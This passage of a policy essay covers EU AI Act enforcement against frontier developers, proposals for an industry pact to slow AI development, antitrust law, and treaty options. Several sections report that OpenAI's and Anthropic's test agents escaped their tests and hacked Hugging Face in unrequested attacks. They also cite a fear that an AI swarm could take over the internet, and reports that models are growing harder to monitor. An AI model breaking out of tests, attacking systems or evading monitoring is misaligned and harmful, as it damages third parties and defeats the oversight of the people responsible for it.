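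The American government lobbied as well. In April 2025 the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU objecting to the code.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Its list has since changed and now has 21 companies that accept the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed despite warning that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

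Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had already announced its refusal in February, months before the final text existed. It had seen two drafts by then and may have had real objections to them, but it evidently did not wait to see whether the experts would fix them.

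DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, though the Act applies to them if they put their models on the European market.

Meta and xAI both signed the White House Accord in 2026, which has no stated penalty and doesn't cover copyright. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the Accord. Meta may accept only promises that nobody can enforce, but concerns about copyright would explain its behaviour about as well. The code covers more than safety, and some companies may have refused it for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. xAI's partial signature suggests that the Commission was wise to let companies sign the safety chapter separately.

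### A year of duties without enforcement

The Act's duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime it held what Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents AI developers before the regulator, describes that year's supervision as very cooperative.

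Cooperation did not get EU officials access to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, although OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model of its own. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as responding that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

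For part of that time, Anthropic could not have shown Mythos 5 to a European regulator because the Commerce Department's June directive was in force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce its risks, and have a model restricted or taken off the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That maximum is at least 15 times what S.B. 53 allows for a single violation. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

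The EU had meanwhile passed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and its rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on time. If pressure from business delayed parts of the Act, the delay mostly helped companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models.

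The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If officials published the number of requests each company received, outsiders could check whether Meta really gets more scrutiny than the signatories.

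The first serious test concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But the hack became public in July, a few weeks before the AI Office could enforce anything.

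The Commission began with talks. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). By mid-October the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests about the incidents (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the office also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

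*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced a formal investigation or fine of either company.

### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

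OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to these incidents.

The exemption has limits that the Commission could use. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. A company's lawyers could reply that "real-world conditions" means a planned product trial, not a test that accidentally reaches the internet. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover any model already on sale at the time. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, which supports the view of Bloomberg's sources that a break-in could count as a failure to assess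 risk during internal research.

If the companies win this argument, the Act will have a serious gap at a stage that even the White House Accord covers. The EU could close the gap by amending the Act, but that would take years and give every company and government involved another chance to lobby. Adding a clearer promise about internal testing to the code would be much faster, but it would cover only the companies that signed it.

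### A small office and a large ally

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to question two companies about a few incidents, but hardly enough to examine every leading model when developers replace them every few months. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and others complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used. RAND's examples of hospitals and military contractors support their case, since those organisations also certified themselves under binding rules.

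The European Commission also has to consider the American government. Most of the developers it supervises are American, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Virkkunen promised in the autumn to keep enforcing the rules, while European critics attacked the pace and resources of enforcement. The Commission may be moving slowly because it fears Washington, lacks staff, or is taking care over a case it expects to defend in court, but outsiders can't yet tell which.

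American pressure hasn't stopped the code or postponed the frontier duties. It could still affect decisions that leave less of a public record, such as whether to open an investigation or how large a fine to propose. A fine of 3% of a leading developer's turnover could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so a tariff threat would probably be most effective just before the Commission imposed such a fine.

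### What the companies were willing to accept

Six large AI developers accepted the whole code, including its tests, reports and security measures, though each could have refused. They were already doing some of this, as they had been before the White House promises. But they also agreed to give a regulator reports it can challenge, which the Accord does not require, most likely because refusing would not have freed them from the Act. This supports the prediction that companies accept more when negotiations are backed by law, though Meta's refusal shows that a large company may still reject a code even when that makes complying with the law harder.

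The law also gives the AI Office an option between accepting a company's poor answers and banning its model. When the Office found the companies' documents insufficient, it sent a formal request, and a company that ignores such a request or answers misleadingly can be fined. American officials who find a voluntary disclosure inadequate can ask again or turn to a drastic measure such as an export directive.

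It was slow, however. If the formal investigations open in January, they will begin about six months after OpenAI disclosed the hack. By then both companies will probably have released models more capable than the ones under investigation.

Officials can still negotiate during enforcement. Before ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to keep test agents off the open internet and let inspectors check. A small office could settle more easily than it could fight a long court case, and a settlement would be easier to defend in Washington than a fine. But officials and the company would negotiate it in private, so the groups that complained about the drafting of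 the code would have good reason to ask who else could see the terms before the Commission accepted them.

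## Agreements meant to cover every developer

If OpenAI promised the European Commission that it would keep its test agents off the open internet, its rivals could go on testing as before. Developers object to almost any safety measure that would slow them down on the grounds that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to one that doesn't. A developer or group of developers can slow down by about as much as its lead over the best outside developer before being overtaken. A single company's lead may be a few weeks. The leading American companies together could slow down by about their lead over China. An agreement that included China would not have this limit, though its members could still cheat.

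### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic itself has said, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

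Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the state legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, then asked the companies on 4 September to make such a deal themselves. Under their proposed "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", developers would jointly negotiate a pact that third parties would verify and that would last until safety research caught up. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Wiener's office, they wanted something that could start at once, not a replacement for government action. Even legislators who had passed binding laws evidently thought a voluntary pact would be quicker.

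OpenAI made its own proposal five days later. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would lobby for national and state laws, work with other developers on "industry-led standards", and seek global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

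In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues for acting now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that hacked Hugging Face worked as a devoted group on attacks nobody had asked for. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now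 could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. But endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, and Hassabis said the details needed working through.

David Sacks, the investor who had advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The dare is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it wouldn't show much about whether the plan works, because the plan assumes that slowing down unilaterally doesn't. The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of their sincerity. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but Karpf (2026)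 points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

### Why a pact may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some agreements almost automatically, including deals between rivals to produce less. A pact to improve models more slowly resembles such a deal. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that some legal experts think a joint pause could count as an "output restriction".

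A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, and they want triple damages and a court order. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

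The complaint relies on the executives' own posts and press reports, not leaked emails, and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that this was an agreement and not four people praising the same idea. Their use of Amodei's request for a waiver is more worrying for anyone who wants a pact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats his question about legality as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, lawyers will advise companies not to ask whether a pact would be legal.

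A company's legal risk depends on what it agrees to. Companies that share news of a dangerous behaviour, or build a common test for it, each remain free to release what they like. Lehane compared such work to the safety information that airlines exchange, and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been cooperating for several weeks without an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks existing law allows more cooperation than the argument over waivers suggests. But only an agreed limit on the rate of progress would gain time, and that is the hardest kind of agreement to defend legally. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

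### What approval would involve

The lightest form of approval is a letter from the Justice Department, sent after companies describe their plan, saying whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue a similar opinion, but neither stops customers from suing. General guidance would also help, but the government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them and was still asking for views on new ones in 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank.

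The Defense Production Act, which Pentagon officials had threatened to use against Anthropic, offers stronger antitrust protection. One section allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this section for medical supplies in 2020. To use it for an agreement to slow AI development, the government would have to argue that the slowdown serves national defence, which the Trump administration seems unlikely to do.

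Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to ease cooperation on safety, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. He thinks they want to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, called the plan "a cartel by another name".

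The suspicion that companies support an agreement to protect their own position is reasonable when the rules bind everyone, since a start-up may not be able to afford to comply. It is less convincing when a pact limits only its members, because a company protecting its position is unlikely to let outsiders catch up. It becomes a concern again if the members write standards that a later law imposes on outsiders such as Cohere.

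In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about such a pact. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, which would avoid much of the legal problem because companies that obey a pace set by statute haven't made an agreement with one another. The SAFE AI Act would take this approach by letting CAISI limit how fast models gain capabilities.

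### How much time a pact could buy

Amodei accepts that pacing within democracies can't exceed their companies' lead over Chinese projects. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer. Chinese developers also learn from American models, and might slow down somewhat if they had less to copy. Even so, the year or two that Amodei wants would be hard to reach without China's participation.

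Someone would also have to check that members kept to the limit. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. An evaluator could tell the other members only whether a company had complied, without revealing its secrets. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator who finds a breach can report it, but the other members' main remedy is to speed up again, which ends the slowdown.

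### A halt that needs no company's consent

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any workable plan must eventually take away AI companies' power to build superintelligence. They want a worldwide halt, enforced by controlling chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make and which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Governments could track the chips from the factory, require owners to keep them in data centres open to inspectors, and forbid large training runs. These rules would bind companies that objected, just as laws against unlicensed uranium enrichment do.

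The book suggests that nobody should hold more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing power is too much, and because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer two years from now could do with 10,000 chips what takes 90,000 today. The book therefore also calls for an end to publishing research on more powerful AI methods. Members of the agreement would have to be willing to destroy a large data centre if a country outside it built one and ignored every warning.

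Such a halt would be easier to check than a slowdown in one respect. Any large unregistered data centre would be a violation, whereas to enforce a slowdown, inspectors would need to know how quickly models inside permitted data centres are improving. But most people would want to keep using the AI they already have, and the same chips can run old models or train new ones. Inspectors would have to tell which the chips were doing or shut down both uses.

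Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build it safely, so taking an extra year or two would probably lead to the same disaster. They and Amodei disagree about treaties mostly because they disagree about whether developers can build AI safely.

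### What governments have agreed so far

No government has signed an agreement that comes close to a halt. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the Accord six weeks earlier, but Microsoft had not, so neither document covers all the leading American developers. European legislators had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a blog post, so the alerts could be useful if members send them promptly.

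Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the UN includes every relevant country. But Guterres can't make any of them negotiate, and a text that nearly 200 governments can accept within a year may be as vague as the Paris Call.

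The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took to establish a hotline for reporting incidents when China's leader visited in September. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. A hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, but it gives their officials a reason to agree on what counts as an incident, and they would need that agreement for any larger deal.

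### Companies or governments

| | Pact between leading companies | Agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Members only | Every developer in the member states, including new ones |
| Checking | Evaluators inside each company | Inspectors, chip records and intelligence agencies |
| Speed | Possibly weeks, if the law allows it | Usually years |
| Hold-outs | Members can do little except speed up | Members can withhold chips and trade |
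| Open-weight models | No control over outsiders' releases | Can forbid new releases, but can't recall old ones |

Companies can't easily punish a hold-out, because rivals who jointly refuse to deal with another company may also break competition law. Governments have punished hold-outs before. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which made joining more attractive, and eventually every country joined. It took effect in 1989, only four years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. It is closer to the problem with AI because its members have to check for secret activity.

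Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a problem for both a pact between companies and a treaty. If four American companies agree to hold back a dangerous capability, their pact delays the danger only until another developer publishes a model that has it. A treaty could prevent the publication. It could also stop people from using large data centres to train a published model further, but running a copy takes far fewer chips and is therefore harder to stop. Each powerful model released before a treaty permanently reduces what the treaty can achieve.

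The two routes can support each other. A company pact might cover the months before a law or treaty takes effect, as Wiener and his colleagues intended, and evaluators could meanwhile learn how to measure the pace of development. The danger, as in the bargaining models, is that legislators relax because the companies appear to have dealt with the problem.

### Bargaining with states

A treaty would not need the companies' consent, but it would need the consent of the US and Chinese governments. Yudkowsky and Soares object to plans that need Sam Altman's consent, and a sceptic could object to a treaty on the same grounds. Their best answer is that a government can force a company to stop, but nobody can safely force a nuclear power, so its consent is unavoidable. They also expect leaders who understand the danger to want a halt for their own sake, but this depends on persuading those leaders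 that the danger is real. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and a government that thinks it is winning a race will demand large concessions in return for stopping.

Developers could still influence a treaty without being able to veto its text. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, and developers can lobby those senators or persuade the president not to negotiate.

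Amodei proposes starting with an easier agreement, a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then trying for tests of models before release, and leaving a speed limit on self-improving AI until last. He compares that limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little if its rival does the same. But each side in the Cold War could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the two countries don't yet have an agreed way to measure how fast each other's AI is improving itself.

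He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks China's cooperation. The controls could help negotiations because China would have less to gain from racing with too few chips. But keeping them also withholds the concession that China would probably value most. American negotiators could offer to sell more chips to data centres that admit inspectors, but if the deal collapsed, China would keep the chips.
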